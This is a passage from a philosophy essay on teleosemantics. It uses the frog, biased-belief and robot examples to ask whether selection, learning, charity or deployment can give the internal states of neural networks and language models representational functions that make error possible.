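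Nanay makes an exception for the mechanisms that produce directly action-guiding representations. An animal that lives on apples has to represent an apple's location, size and weight to pick it up. The exception applies to the mechanisms rather than to each representation, because a single true belief may do no good. If you rightly believe that there is a tiger in front of you but also believe that tigers love being teased, you would be safer if you hadn't noticed the tiger.

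Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, show that selection can favour a creature that makes mistakes over one that makes none, even if a true belief about something is never worse for the creature than a false one. They compare two frogs that encounter flies and airgun pellets. The safe frog can't tell flies from pellets. Whenever it sees either, it believes *fly or pellet*, which is always true, and eats the thing. The risk-prone frog believes either *fly* or *pellet*, sometimes wrongly, and eats only what it believes to be a fly.

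In an invented example, a frog sees 40 flies and 60 pellets. Eating a fly gains it 10 units, and swallowing a pellet loses it 15. The risk-prone frog misidentifies one fly in ten and one pellet in ten.

| | Safe frog | Risk-prone frog |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 0 | 10 |
| Flies eaten | 40 (gains 400) | 36 (gains 360) |
| Pellets eaten | 60 (loses 900) | 6 (loses 90) |
| Total | −500 | 270 |

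In general, let *f* and *g* be the proportions of flies and pellets, *b* the benefit of a fly and *c* the cost of a pellet. Let *m* be the probability that the risk-prone frog takes a fly for a pellet, and *n* the probability that it takes a pellet for a fly. It does better than the safe frog if and only if

c·g·(1 − n) > b·f·m.

The left side is the harm it avoids by recognising pellets, and the right side is the benefit it loses by taking flies for pellets. Roche and Sober describe an extreme case in which there are five pellets for every fly and a pellet does forty times as much harm as a fly does good. The risk-prone frog then does better even if it misidentifies 99 per cent of what it sees. A frog that never snapped at either would do better still, so the case shows only which of the two frogs does better.

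If two frogs face the same payoffs and choose between the same beliefs, the one that makes fewer errors is fitter, so Roche and Sober do not conclude that error is good for frogs. The risk-prone frog is fitter than the safe one because it can draw a distinction that the safe frog can't, even though drawing it leads to errors.

This helps the teleosemanticist, because the dispute is largely about how often selection makes beliefs true, whereas a mechanism's function depends on why selection kept it. The risk-prone frog's whole advantage comes from the times when it correctly identifies a pellet. Stich himself described an over-cautious process as likely to yield true beliefs "when it counts". A teleosemanticist can agree and add that those occasions give the beliefs their function.

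### Beliefs that help by being false

Some beliefs may be useful for a different reason. Suppose Nina believes that she drives better than nine people in ten, although she has had three accidents this year. If selection favoured the mechanism behind such beliefs because they kept people cheerful and willing to try things, then the benefit didn't depend on the occasional true one, because a flattering belief can encourage someone just as well when it is false.

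Sullivan-Bissett (2017), in *Biological Function and Epistemic Normativity*, draws on work by Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett, who distinguish false beliefs caused by a malfunction from those produced by mechanisms working as they should. McKay and Dennett put unrealistically positive beliefs about oneself in the second group, citing evidence that links them to good mental health. Sullivan-Bissett concludes that our belief-producing mechanisms have two functions, which are to produce true beliefs and to produce "organising" beliefs that protect self-esteem, prevent psychological damage and generally help a person to function.

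Sullivan-Bissett argues that the simpler account, on which the only function is to produce useful beliefs, is true but trivial, since whatever has a biological function is useful. We understand a chameleon's skin better if we say that its patterns are useful as camouflage than if we say only that they are useful. Likewise, some beliefs are useful because they are true, and others are useful in another way.

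Teleosemantics can still explain why Nina's belief is false. Her concepts of driving and of being better than other people get their contents from the many other thoughts in which she uses them, and these concepts determine the content of her belief. But the belief's falsity no longer shows that it fails to perform its function. If its function is to keep up her confidence, and it does, then premise 3 seems to be right about her. In Nina's version of the mirror case, a blow to the head stops her from forming flattering beliefs, and she now counts her accidents and judges her driving accurately. She is reasoning better even though the mechanism is failing.

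Some will doubt that selection favoured overconfidence. Sullivan-Bissett mentions that overconfident beliefs might instead come from a malfunction of the general capacity to form true beliefs. They could also be a side effect of something else that selection favoured. Even so, it would be rash for a theory of rationality to assume that no bias ever helped anyone's ancestors.

### Good methods of forming beliefs

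A defender of teleosemantics can also give up premise 1. Teleosemantics is a theory of what makes thoughts true or false, and it need not say what makes an inference good or bad. Whether a belief is true is a separate question from whether it was inferred well. A careful doctor, for example, can reach a false diagnosis from misleading symptoms. So if the objection succeeds, it refutes the claim that all rational standards are functions. Someone can reject that claim and still think that content depends on functions.

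That saves the theory of content but leaves good reasoning unexplained. But content can explain some of it. If the logician thinks that London is larger than Paris, Paris larger than St Louis and St Louis larger than London, those thoughts cannot all be true. The inference is bad because of what the thoughts mean, whatever natural selection or teachers shaped the logician's brain to do. Functions help to give the thoughts their contents, and those contents determine which conclusions follow.

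Most reasoning isn't deductive, and here Sullivan-Bissett's account of epistemic norms helps. Epistemic norms are rules about how to form beliefs, such as believing only what your evidence supports. Many philosophers think they apply to you whatever you happen to want. On Sullivan-Bissett's account, all that really exists is a biological standard and some ways of meeting it:

- Beliefs that come from mechanisms working to produce true beliefs are correct if they are true. This is only a fact about biological history, so it does not imply that anyone ought to believe anything.
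- Some methods make it more likely that a belief will meet this standard. They include trusting ordinary perception unless there is a reason not to, respecting logic, and learning from experience.
- Epistemic norms are just these methods. People mistake them for commands because it is useful to do so. Someone who treats the truth as a binding reason to believe something will probably end up with more true beliefs.

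The account explains how a creature can work as designed and still reason badly. Its beliefs have the function of being true, but whether its methods are good ways of getting true beliefs depends on the world, not on whether someone built it to use them. The robot trusts its maker even when he is drunk or joking, and a robot that checked for this would be right more often. So premise 3 is false of the robot, because its design includes a poor method of getting true beliefs.

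It would be a mistake to assume that the robot's method must be poor, though. Suppose that the engineer is right 99 per cent of the time and the sensors 90 per cent of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the cellar is as likely to be wet as dry. If he says that it is dry and the sensors say that it is wet, the probability that it is dry is

(0.99 × 0.1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) ≈ 0.92.

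The robot should believe him, and the loose wire would make it a worse judge of cellars. The robot seems to reason badly only because we assume he is less reliable than this.

Sullivan-Bissett's account is less able to explain what is wrong with trusting a reliable source for no reason. If the robot has no evidence that the engineer is usually right, many people would say that it was lucky, however well its method works. A defender of the account can reply that checking one's sources is a good method because it leads to truth in more situations. That is plausible as general advice, but it implies that there would be nothing wrong with never checking in a world where checking never helped.

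The account handles Nina's case least well. Sullivan-Bissett says that the standard of truth does not apply to organising beliefs, so some false beliefs are correct. Nina's belief would then be false but correct, and she would apparently have no reason to form it more carefully. This is hard to accept, because other people will rely on what she believes about her driving. If she applies to drive a school bus, the parents will care about her accidents and not her self-esteem. We can assess a belief by how well it fits the evidence even if producing it served a biological function, just as we can assess a flattering portrait by how closely it resembles the sitter.

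It is also odd for someone to regard a belief of their own in this way. Sullivan-Bissett's earlier *Belief, Truth, and Biological Function* (2014) discusses the fact that when you ask yourself whether to believe something, you at once find yourself asking whether it is true. Nina can't decide to think well of her driving just because it would cheer her up. Sullivan-Bissett explains this by human biological history and thinks other believers might be different. But if it is true of Nina, then as soon as she asks whether she really is a good driver, she is using the standard that her organising belief supposedly escapes.

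### What a person has learned

Learning can give a creature functions, which the objection overlooks by treating evolution or a designer as their only source. The logician's brain did not evolve to do formal logic, and presumably acquired that function during years of training, as Smith acquired the ability to add. So when the logician gets the cities the wrong way round, something fails to do what the training shaped it to do. If we count learned functions, the logician isn't working exactly as selected, and so is not an example of premise 2. The standard also belongs to the logician in a way that an evolved standard doesn't, since someone with an identical genome but a different education would not have it.

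But learning doesn't always improve reasoning. Suppose a teacher rewards a pupil whenever she agrees with him and ignores her when she points out his mistakes. She learns to believe whatever the person in charge says. Her habit now has a learned function, which it performs even when she defers to someone who is wrong. The objection therefore applies as strongly to learned functions as to selected ones. The pupil is much like the robot, except that her teacher may not have meant to make her trusting.

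A person can also set a standard by intending something. If the pupil wants to find out whether vaccines are safe and just asks the most senior person in the room, she has chosen a bad way to do what she intends. On Millikan's view her intention has a derived function, so this is still a functional standard. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* argues against Millikan that biological function is not the only thing that makes intentions purposeful. It accepts that intentions and the brain mechanisms behind them both have functions, but argues that an agent's intention has a more immediate purpose that doesn't reduce to the mechanism's ultimate purpose.

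On either view, the pupil has failed at something she was trying to do, so we can call the failure her own even though the explanation for it lies with her teacher. This answer covers only people who are trying to get at the truth, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with someone who believes whatever is comfortable and doesn't want to do otherwise.

### Fault and blame

According to Premise 4, bad reasoning is the creature's own failure. This could mean that the failure occurs in the creature, or that the creature is to blame for it. In the first, weaker sense, the premise is true of the robot, but it doesn't show that the standard came from anywhere other than the robot's design. If a badly designed bridge falls down, the bridge has failed, but the engineer is to blame. Similarly, if the sleeper in Dennett's story built a gullible robot and another machine talked it into abandoning the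 capsule, the robot would have been wrong to believe the other machine, and the sleeper would have designed it badly.

The stronger sense does not always apply. Toribio describes Ngok Keir, who heard noises outside his house in Sudan and threw his fish spear at what he took to be a marauding monkey. He killed a woman who was harvesting grain. The court acquitted him because monkeys often raided the crops there, spearing them was legal, and he did not know she was human. His belief was false, but in the court's view he wasn't to blame for it.

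*Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* notes that an agent is to blame for breaking a norm only if the action stands in the right relation to the agent, and that philosophers have explained this relation in several ways. Some say the action must come from the agent's intentions, some that it must come from a process that responds to reasons, and others that it must be grounded in the agent's own commitments. None of these conditions depends on where the norm came from, so a standard could come from selection while responsibility for meeting it comes from the ability to respond to reasons.

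On the second view, the logician is to blame because they would correct the mistake if someone pointed it out, but the robot isn't, because nothing could persuade it to doubt the engineer. That seems right, and we can still say that the robot reasons badly. Nina is somewhere in between. If a friend mentioned her accidents, she might change her mind, or she might blame the other drivers.

Toribio would say that this concedes the main point, because teleosemantics then doesn't explain the kind of error a thinker is responsible for. Toribio argues that teleological theories define right and wrong by success in tasks such as finding food, whereas the logician's claim about St Louis would be false even if it never affected what anyone did. But a teleosemanticist doesn't have to say that every false belief leads to practical failure. Past success gave certain concepts their contents, and the logician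 can combine those concepts in a belief that has no practical use. Toribio is right that responsibility needs further explanation, but it doesn't follow that the standard for truth needs a different source.

This reply does not address the mirror case. We can think that the robot reasons better without the engineer even if we don't blame it for trusting him. To explain why it does, we have to appeal to the truth of its beliefs and the quality of its methods, and in Nina's case to a standard that her bias was not selected to meet.

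### Rationality as a condition of having beliefs

Davidson found such a standard in interpretation. To work out what someone believes, we have to assume that the person is mostly consistent and mostly right (the principle of charity). Roche and Sober quote a passage in which Davidson adds that we also try to see the person as "a lover of the good", and that we judge what is true or good by our own views. On this view, a creature that was wrong about everything and drew no sensible conclusions would have no beliefs at all, so it wouldn't count as a terrible reasoner.

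An alternative to premise 1 is charity. On this view, the standards of good reasoning are part of what it is to have beliefs, so they apply to anything that has beliefs, whether it evolved or was built. Nina fails to meet those standards even if her overconfidence evolved, and the robot meets them better after its wire comes loose. Dennett relies on a similar assumption in taking the intentional stance. He supposes that selection usually makes creatures rational enough for the stance to work, which is one reason his dispute with Stich mattered to him.

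Mistakes are harder to explain with the principle of charity. If we should interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible are true, then an interpretation on which all of them are true is better than one on which a tenth are false. By that standard, we should interpret a frog's state as *fly or pellet* rather than *fly*, since it would then be true in both cases, and the disjunction problem would return. Davidson would refuse to apply the principle to frogs, because he thought that creatures without language had no thoughts. With Joan, he could say that we must interpret all her beliefs together. She also believes that the animal miaows and drinks milk, and these beliefs make more sense if she thinks it is a cat.

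A person can have many false beliefs at once. Demski imagines a blindfolded person in Paris who is convinced they are in London and has a detailed but completely wrong idea of the nearby streets. The person's years of true beliefs might still justify interpreting these ones as false, but Demski doubts that true beliefs will always outweigh false ones. On a teleosemantic theory, each symbol is about whatever shaped it, so a mistake involving one symbol does not change what the others are about.

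Roche and Sober suggest that we judge interpretations by how well they predict, which sometimes means attributing errors. They use a formula due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which rewards a model for fitting the data and subtracts a point for each number that has to be adjusted to make it fit:

score = log(probability of the data on the fitted model) − number of adjustable parameters.

If a model on which flies cause a frog's state has one parameter and gives the data a probability of 1/10, it scores about −3.3. A model that lists ten retinal patterns, each with its own parameter, may raise the probability to 9/10 but scores about −10.1. The fly model therefore scores higher, though it fits the data less well. This result depends on the patterns having different effects. If a single parameter covered all ten, the retinal model would score about −1.1, higher than the fly model. Roche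 and Sober connect these models to meaning by assuming, for the sake of the exercise, that a state means whatever raises its probability. They aim to explain what counts as evidence about a state's content, not what gives it that content.

June Ku, who works on philosophy and AI, has turned charity into a formal procedure, with the eventual aim of telling an AI what people value. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the human brains in it. The procedure first looks for the decision algorithm that a brain is running. Roughly, this is a set of beliefs and preferences together with rules for updating them and choosing actions. The best candidate meets three requirements:

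- It matches the brain's causal structure. Let *B* take a brain from one state to the next, let *D* do the same for the algorithm, and let *t* translate brain states into states of the algorithm. Then, leaving out inputs, *t*(*B*(*x*)) = *D*(*t*(*x*)) for every brain state *x*. In other words, it makes no difference whether you let the brain run and then translate, or translate and then let the algorithm run.
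- It compresses the brain's behaviour, which means that it allows a short description of what the brain would do in all sorts of situations.
- It maximises charity. A later outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, gives more specific conditions. The beliefs should obey the laws of probability, the choices should serve the preferences, and the algorithm should explain as much as possible.

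The requirements limit one another. An interpreter guided only by charity could credit anyone with perfect reasoning, but the causal structure of the brain would rule out most such interpretations. Ku describes the approach as combining Dennett's intentional stance with David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. Because the approach depends only on a brain's present structure and how that brain would respond, an interpreter using it could attribute beliefs to Swampman.

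We could not tell from compression alone when a creature is reasoning badly. In the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues, John suggests that we can treat something as optimised for an objective if a program that maximises the objective describes that thing in far fewer bits than other programs do. The engineer's robot would be easy to describe as maximising agreement with the engineer. On that description, its trust would be the purpose of the design, and we would have no grounds for calling it a mistake.

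Adding charity doesn't help with the robot either. Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 1 to the cellar being dry once the engineer has said so. By the laws of probability, no sensor reading can then lower that figure. Its beliefs are coherent, and walking downstairs makes sense given those beliefs and a wish to fetch something from the cellar. A robot standing in half a metre of water could therefore meet all of Ku's requirements.

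Ku's procedure is more useful in Nina's case. It looks for ordinary preferences and also for higher-order criteria, which people use to decide what to value or how to make decisions. It then asks what someone would value after satisfying those criteria, and counts changes that come from noise or bias as distortions. A reader objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste". Ku answered that a change is a distortion if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria, which may differ between agents. The procedure applies this test to values, but we could extend it to beliefs. If Nina thinks people should judge drivers by their records, her opinion of her own driving fails by a standard she accepts, however useful that opinion was to her ancestors.

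The robot may not have any such criteria, because the engineer had no reason to include them. To say that it is mistaken about the cellar, we have to look at what its belief is for. Its legs need the cellar to be dry, and the engineer saying that it is dry doesn't make it so.

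## Whether training gives an AI system functions

The engineer wired his robot himself, so he could decide what its states would respond to. The developers of a modern AI system instead choose a general structure and some data, and training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the system does. If training is enough like natural selection or learning, it may give the system's internal states selected functions, and so make them capable of error.

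### How gradient descent changes a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another, mostly by multiplying and adding. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) explains that a network's structure defines a class of possible networks, which differ only in numbers such as the weights, and that training picks one of them.

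Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate this with SmartCredit, an imaginary program that gives a bank's customers credit scores. Its training goes roughly as follows:

1. The developers enter data about a past customer whom a human assessor has already scored.
2. The network produces a score of its own.
3. A formula called the loss function measures how far this is from the assessor's score.
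4. For each weight, an algorithm calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and by how much.
5. The algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss.
6. The process repeats with other customers, over and over.

This is gradient descent. If *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of each step, the rule for a weight *w* is

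new *w* = *w* − η × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*).

Suppose a network has one weight, which multiplies the input, and the loss is the square of the error. The input is 2, the right output is 6, and *w* starts at 1. The output is then 2 and the loss is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the loss. If η is 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss falls to 5.76. Another step takes *w* to 2.28 and the loss to about 2.07. Further steps bring *w* closer to 3, which gives the right output.

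A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is first pre-trained to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, use the opening of *Anna Karenina* as an example. Given "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and gradient descent adjusts the weights to make "way" more probable. Developers then fine-tune the model. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer.

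Cappelen and Dever point out that the program that became SmartCredit could have learned to identify people's political affiliations or favourite films if it had been trained on different examples. So if anything inside SmartCredit is about credit, that is presumably because of its training or use, not its original structure.

### Whether this is selection

Natural selection works on a population whose members survive or reproduce at different rates. Gradient descent usually works on a single network, which doesn't reproduce. But the weights do change or persist because of their effects on the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein think this is similar enough, and hold that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss.

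They mention one important difference between evolution and training. Mutations are random, whereas gradient descent changes weights in the direction that helps. They don't think this affects whether training confers functions, and they seem to be right. Pumping would still explain why there are hearts if the mutations had not been random. Most teleosemantic theories also let learning confer functions, though it doesn't usually depend on random variation.

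In one respect, training fits Wright's account of function better than natural selection does. Natural selection probably doesn't explain why a particular zebra has stripes, but gradient descent sets each weight in a network by calculating that weight's effect on the loss, so these effects explain why a particular network has its weights.

A more serious difficulty is that a selected function is something earlier items actually did, whereas the algorithm responds to what a change *would* do. It doesn't move *w* from 1 to 1.8 because a weight of 1.8 has done well in the past. The answer is to look at many steps together. Suppose part of SmartCredit comes to respond to missed payments, and this reduces the loss. Later examples push the same weights in various directions, but the component survives because the loss would rise again without it. Selection can maintain a trait in the same way.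 By the end of training, the component is there partly because of what earlier versions of it did.

Not everything that survives training has a function, however. If a weight makes no difference to the loss, its gradient is zero and it stays at its random initial value. Such a weight has no function because nothing it does explains why it persists.

Garson's later theory also requires a population whose members affect each other's access to a common resource. A network's components might meet this requirement. If two could correct the same error and one does so first, the other has no error left to correct and its slope falls to zero. Calling the remaining error a resource stretches the word, though perhaps no more than calling a father's attention a resource does.

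Millikan and others who think functions require copying could appeal to derived functions instead. People have copied gradient descent from project to project because it produces networks with low loss. A component of such a network could therefore derive a function from the algorithm, as an octopus's new skin pattern derives one from the mechanism that produced it.

If a theory allows learning to confer functions, then training seems able to confer them too. But "reducing the loss" doesn't specify what a component represents, just as "increasing fitness" didn't specify what the frog represents. We still need to know what the component had to correspond to in order to reduce the loss.

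### What predicting words might select for

Goldstein and Levinstein look for representations among a model's activations, the temporary patterns of activity while it processes a text. Researchers study activations with probes, separate programs that learn to predict some fact from the activations alone. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a model that learned to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board, yet probes predicted from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, and were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time.

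A successful probe shows only a correlation. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that correlation alone can't determine what a model's states represent, for the reason Fodor gave with the disjunction problem. They add that this matters in practice because, according to a recent result they discuss, larger models have more accidental correlations between their activations and outside facts.

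A better test is to change the activations. When researchers altered Othello-GPT's internal state so that one of the opponent's discs registered as the model's own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board. So the model uses this state to make its predictions. But teleosemantics also requires showing that training favoured the state because it corresponded to the board.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that training does give language models functions. They distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next word, from ultimate functions that it may perform by predicting words. A model can predict text well either by memorising sequences of words or by keeping track of whatever made people write them. Because the same situation can be described in many ways, the second method is much more efficient, and training tends to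 favour it. For Othello-GPT, the second method meant keeping track of the board.

Goldstein and Levinstein make a similar point about physics textbooks, whose text is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. On this view, a model can represent the world to help it predict words, just as an animal may represent food to help it survive.

Othello is an unusually favourable example, though. The rules and the list of moves determine where every disc is, even if nobody ever played the game on a board, so the position is arguably a fact about the text. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves describe the rules as a kind of language that makes some moves grammatical. Geography is a better test, and they report that probes can recover the locations of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama 2, a model that learned only from text. But this too is mostly evidence of correlation. Coelho Mollo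 and Millière claim only that pre-training can select for states about the world in limited domains.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can take on such a task temporarily. In one experiment, researchers gave a model a few examples that matched colour names with numerical codes, and it worked out codes for other colours. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that processing the examples can itself select activations that suit the task. This is less convincing, since no weights change and nothing persists because of its effects. Selection may well have produced the ability to use examples, but then the new activations would have derived functions at most.

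### What fine-tuning adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière make a stronger case for fine-tuning. In their simplest example, judges choose the more accurate of two answers, and training then makes answers like the chosen ones more probable. If the judges choose well, success depends on how things are as well as on which words usually follow which, so training favours internal states that track how things are. Such a state can have the function of carrying information about the world even if the model still makes mistakes, just as the beavers' splashes can have a function even if most of them are false.

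The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that fine-tuning is fairly marginal. Models write impressive text without it, so it would be odd if fine-tuning determined whether they have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's output is impressive is a separate question from whether its states are about anything. Some very simple animals have states about the world, and a complicated system might produce impressive text without them. This is a good reply for anyone who already accepts teleosemantics, since a small change in what selection rewards can change what a trait is for.

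Coelho Mollo and Millière's view also implies that giving a model visual input doesn't help by itself. CLIP, for example, learned to match photographs with captions, and they doubt that success at this task was enough to give its states functions that concern anything beyond pictures and captions.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, challenges both halves of their argument. It concludes that a pre-trained model's states represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning which words tend to appear together, and that fine-tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in texts and in their judgements of a model's answers. On this view, neither stage makes the states represent the world.

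The first conclusion is plausible. Suppose everyone who had ever written about France had the same mistaken map in mind. A model trained on their writing would predict it better if its states matched that map than if they matched the real France. A frog, by contrast, benefits from eating a fly only if the fly is food, whatever anyone has written about flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that most writing about France isn't mistaken, so a model that matches the writing does so by matching France. The disagreement is then about whether the model's states have the function of matching the writing or France itself, which is further back in the causal chain. Philosophers had the same kind of disagreement about the frog.

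To illustrate the second conclusion, suppose that judges assess answers to 100 questions and are wrong about five. The judges would approve 95 answers from a model that always gives the true answer, and all 100 from a model that always gives the answer they believe. Where the two answers differ, training favours the one the judges believe. Even in the other 95 cases, a true answer helped the model only because the judges believed it. On Millikan's approach, we look for the condition that explains success, and here that seems to be the judges' agreement.

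A defender could say that the developers chose these judges to make the model truthful. They probably did, but this defense appeals to the developers' intentions as well as to what the training rewarded. The challenge is weaker when nobody's opinion affects the score. For instance, developers can train a model to write programs and score it by running them, so a program that crashes gets a low score even if everyone thought it would work.

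The paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at the world. If this is right, a model could give good medical advice even if its states were only about what people believe. But when it repeated a popular mistake about medicine, those states would still be correct, because people do believe it.

Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, raises a more basic doubt. Wu thinks it is unclear whether language models have any states that they use because of what those states are about, or only states that compress statistical patterns. Wu also requires that a failure count as a failure within the system's own organisation, not just to an observer. This condition is stricter than most teleosemanticists accept, since they allow that a frog that swallows a pellet can misrepresent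 even though it may never register that anything went wrong.

### Functions from the people who deploy a system

Because a model's makers don't know what its parts do, we can't easily avoid these disputes by saying that the parts get their functions from the makers, as a corkscrew's parts do. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the procedure for training a network is not mysterious, and that students often program it themselves. But nobody can grasp how all the numbers in the finished network combine to produce its behaviour.

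The philosopher Clint Hurshman argued in 2024 that parts of such networks therefore lack functions derived from intentions:

1. A part gets a function from an engineer's intentions only if the engineer has suitable beliefs about what that part does.
2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the parts of an opaque network.
3. So these parts get no functions from engineers' intentions.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, rejects the first premise. ("Etiological" functions are ones that depend on history.) It defines deployment functions in two steps:

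- An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
- If the system has the deployment function G, a component has the deployment function F if it contributes to G by doing F.

A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if it learned only to predict words. One of its components might then have the function of carrying information about dates, even if nobody knows the component exists.

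The paper's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea. According to the paper, forming these structures was therefore a function of the minerals. This seems a good counterexample to Hurshman's first premise, although Hurshman could say that the minerals were merely useful and that only the concrete had a function.

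The paper sets three tests for a theory of representational functions in AI:

| Test | How deployment functions are supposed to meet it |
|---|---|
| Normativity | The system is supposed to do what people deploy it to do, so a component that fails to make its usual contribution is malfunctioning. |
| Misrepresentation | A component with the function of carrying information about something can fail to carry it. |
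| Explanatory relevance | Researchers want to explain how components help with the tasks that people use a model for now. |

According to the paper, functions from training meet the first two tests but fail the third. Cummins's causal-role functions fail the first test.

It is less clear that deployment functions meet the first test. The definition gives a component the function F if it contributes to the system's task by doing F. A component that can't do F doesn't contribute in this way, so it seems to have no function to fail at. Joe's damaged pineal gland caused the same problem for Cummins. Adding the word "usual" helps with a component that normally works but occasionally fails. It may also help with one damaged copy of a model, if we can compare it with thousands of intact copies. But it doesn't help with a component that has stopped being useful in every copy.

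The third test also gives more support than the paper acknowledges to the view that training gives an AI system functions. Researchers want to know how a model performs its present tasks, but they also want to predict when it will fail. If a component fails because it learned a shortcut that used to work, its training explains much of the failure.

The two theories differ most clearly over a model with no training. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a Swampman of this kind, a network whose randomly chosen starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They conclude that its states are not about anything, because nothing in its past makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its weights result from the original's training.) They also consider a model that has only been pre-trained but happens to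 end up with the weights of a fine-tuned one. In their view, it lacks whatever contents the other model owes to fine-tuning.

On the deployment theory, the swamp model gets its functions as soon as somebody starts using it. That seems sensible for a business that has to decide whether the model is making mistakes. But these functions depend on what people want from the model, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière hoped to show that a model's states could have meaning without depending on anyone's interpretation. A purpose that comes from users is not quite an interpretation, since users can want accurate answers without having any view about what the activations mean. The purpose is still derived, though, and the swamp model would lose it if people stopped using the model.

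### A phrase that went with true answers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions using web pages, and judges mark each answer as true or false. On the training pages, 90 per cent of claims that follow the phrase "records show" are true, compared with only 30 per cent of other claims. A component, K, comes to activate when the phrase precedes a claim, and later parts of the network respond by making the model more likely to repeat the claim.

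The company then uses the model to answer factual questions. Someone asks when a certain bridge opened, and the model finds a page with the sentence "Records show that the bridge opened in 1932". K becomes active and the model answers "1932", but the bridge actually opened in 1934.

The model's answer is wrong, but whether K is wrong depends on what K means. For each of three possible contents, the table shows whether K would be true or an error in three situations. In the last situation, the phrase is missing and a stray pattern in the text has activated K.

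| If K means that … | Phrase present, claim false, judges would reject it | Phrase present, claim false, judges would accept it | Phrase missing, claim true, judges would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| the phrase is there | true | true | error |
| the claim is true | error | error | true |
| the judges would accept the claim | error | true | true |

The training history can support any of these rows. If we extend Neander's theory of perception to K, its content is the phrase, because that is what it was selected for responding to, and K is correct about the bridge. Millikan would look at how later parts of the network use K. Those parts make the model repeat the claim, and Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that repeating a claim succeeded in training because the claim was true, so K is mistaken about the bridge. If the 2026 challenge is right and fine-tuning directs states towards people's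 beliefs, we also need to know what the judges would have thought. 1932 may be a common mistake that they would have made too, in which case K is correct.

On the deployment theory, K's function depends on how K helps the model answer questions now, not on training. As long as the phrase still goes with true claims, K helps by carrying information about which claims are true, so K is mistaken about the bridge. But K also helps by detecting the phrase, since that is how it carries the information. The definition allows both functions, so the theory needs a further principle for choosing between them, as theories of the frog did.

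The theories differ more sharply if the world changes. Suppose the owners of unreliable websites notice that the phrase gets their pages quoted, and add it to all their pages. Claims that follow it are now true only 30 per cent of the time, no more often than other claims. K no longer helps the model answer questions, and may well make its answers worse. On the deployment theory, K apparently no longer has a function, so it no longer misrepresents anything. If training instead gave K the content that the claim is true, K is now false 70 per cent of the time.

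The second description is better because it explains what has gone wrong. The model keeps repeating false claims because K still affects the answers as it did when the phrase was a good sign of truth. A defender of deployment functions could say that K keeps the function it had when the company first deployed the model. But K's function would then still depend on its history, in this case a history of use rather than training.

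Other changes favour the deployment theory. Suppose K made no difference during training and survived only by chance, but turns out to help the model recognise forged documents. Training has then given K no function. If people deploy the model to detect forgeries, it seems natural to say that K is wrong when it is active for a genuine document. On a theory based on selection, K could be wrong only once people had kept or copied the model partly because of what K does.

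### What the model's words mean

Anyone who reads English can see, without knowing anything about K, that "The bridge opened in 1932" is false. Goldstein and Levinstein treat the meaning of a model's text and the content of its internal states as separate questions. They compare the model to someone with beliefs and desires who sounds out French sentences without knowing French. We can't learn whether this person has a mind by deciding whether the sentences mean anything when the person says them.

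Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that if a model's internal states are about the world and help cause what it writes, the text gets its meaning from them. Grindrod doubts that the internal states are about the world but argues that the text can be meaningful anyway. One of his arguments applies Millikan's theory of language.

For Millikan, words and grammatical forms are conventions that people keep copying because of what they do for both speakers and hearers. Statements have the function of producing true beliefs in hearers, and people keep making them and listening to them because they do this often enough. A word's meaning comes from its history of copying, so a speaker doesn't need a particular thought or intention each time. An ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence in the sand means nothing, because its shape is a coincidence. But a language model writes "bridge" because of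 how people have used that word, and they have used it that way because of its function. Grindrod concludes that the model's words belong to the same history as everyone else's.

He tries to exclude very simple programs, such as one that always chooses the word that most often follows the previous one. He thinks a language model's training makes it sensitive to the reasons people use a word, whereas the simple program picks up only shallow patterns. Millikan's theory probably doesn't support this distinction. The simple program also produces "bridge" because people have written that word, and they wrote it because of what it does. If copying is what matters, the program's words seem to have their ordinary meanings too, even when it strings them together into nonsense.

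If Grindrod is right about language models, the answer about the bridge is false because of what the English words mean, whichever row of the table is right about K. If K meant only that the phrase was there, K could have been correct even though the sentence it helped to produce was false. A false sentence therefore doesn't show that any state inside the model misrepresented the bridge.

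## What an artificial agent's goals are, and who sets them

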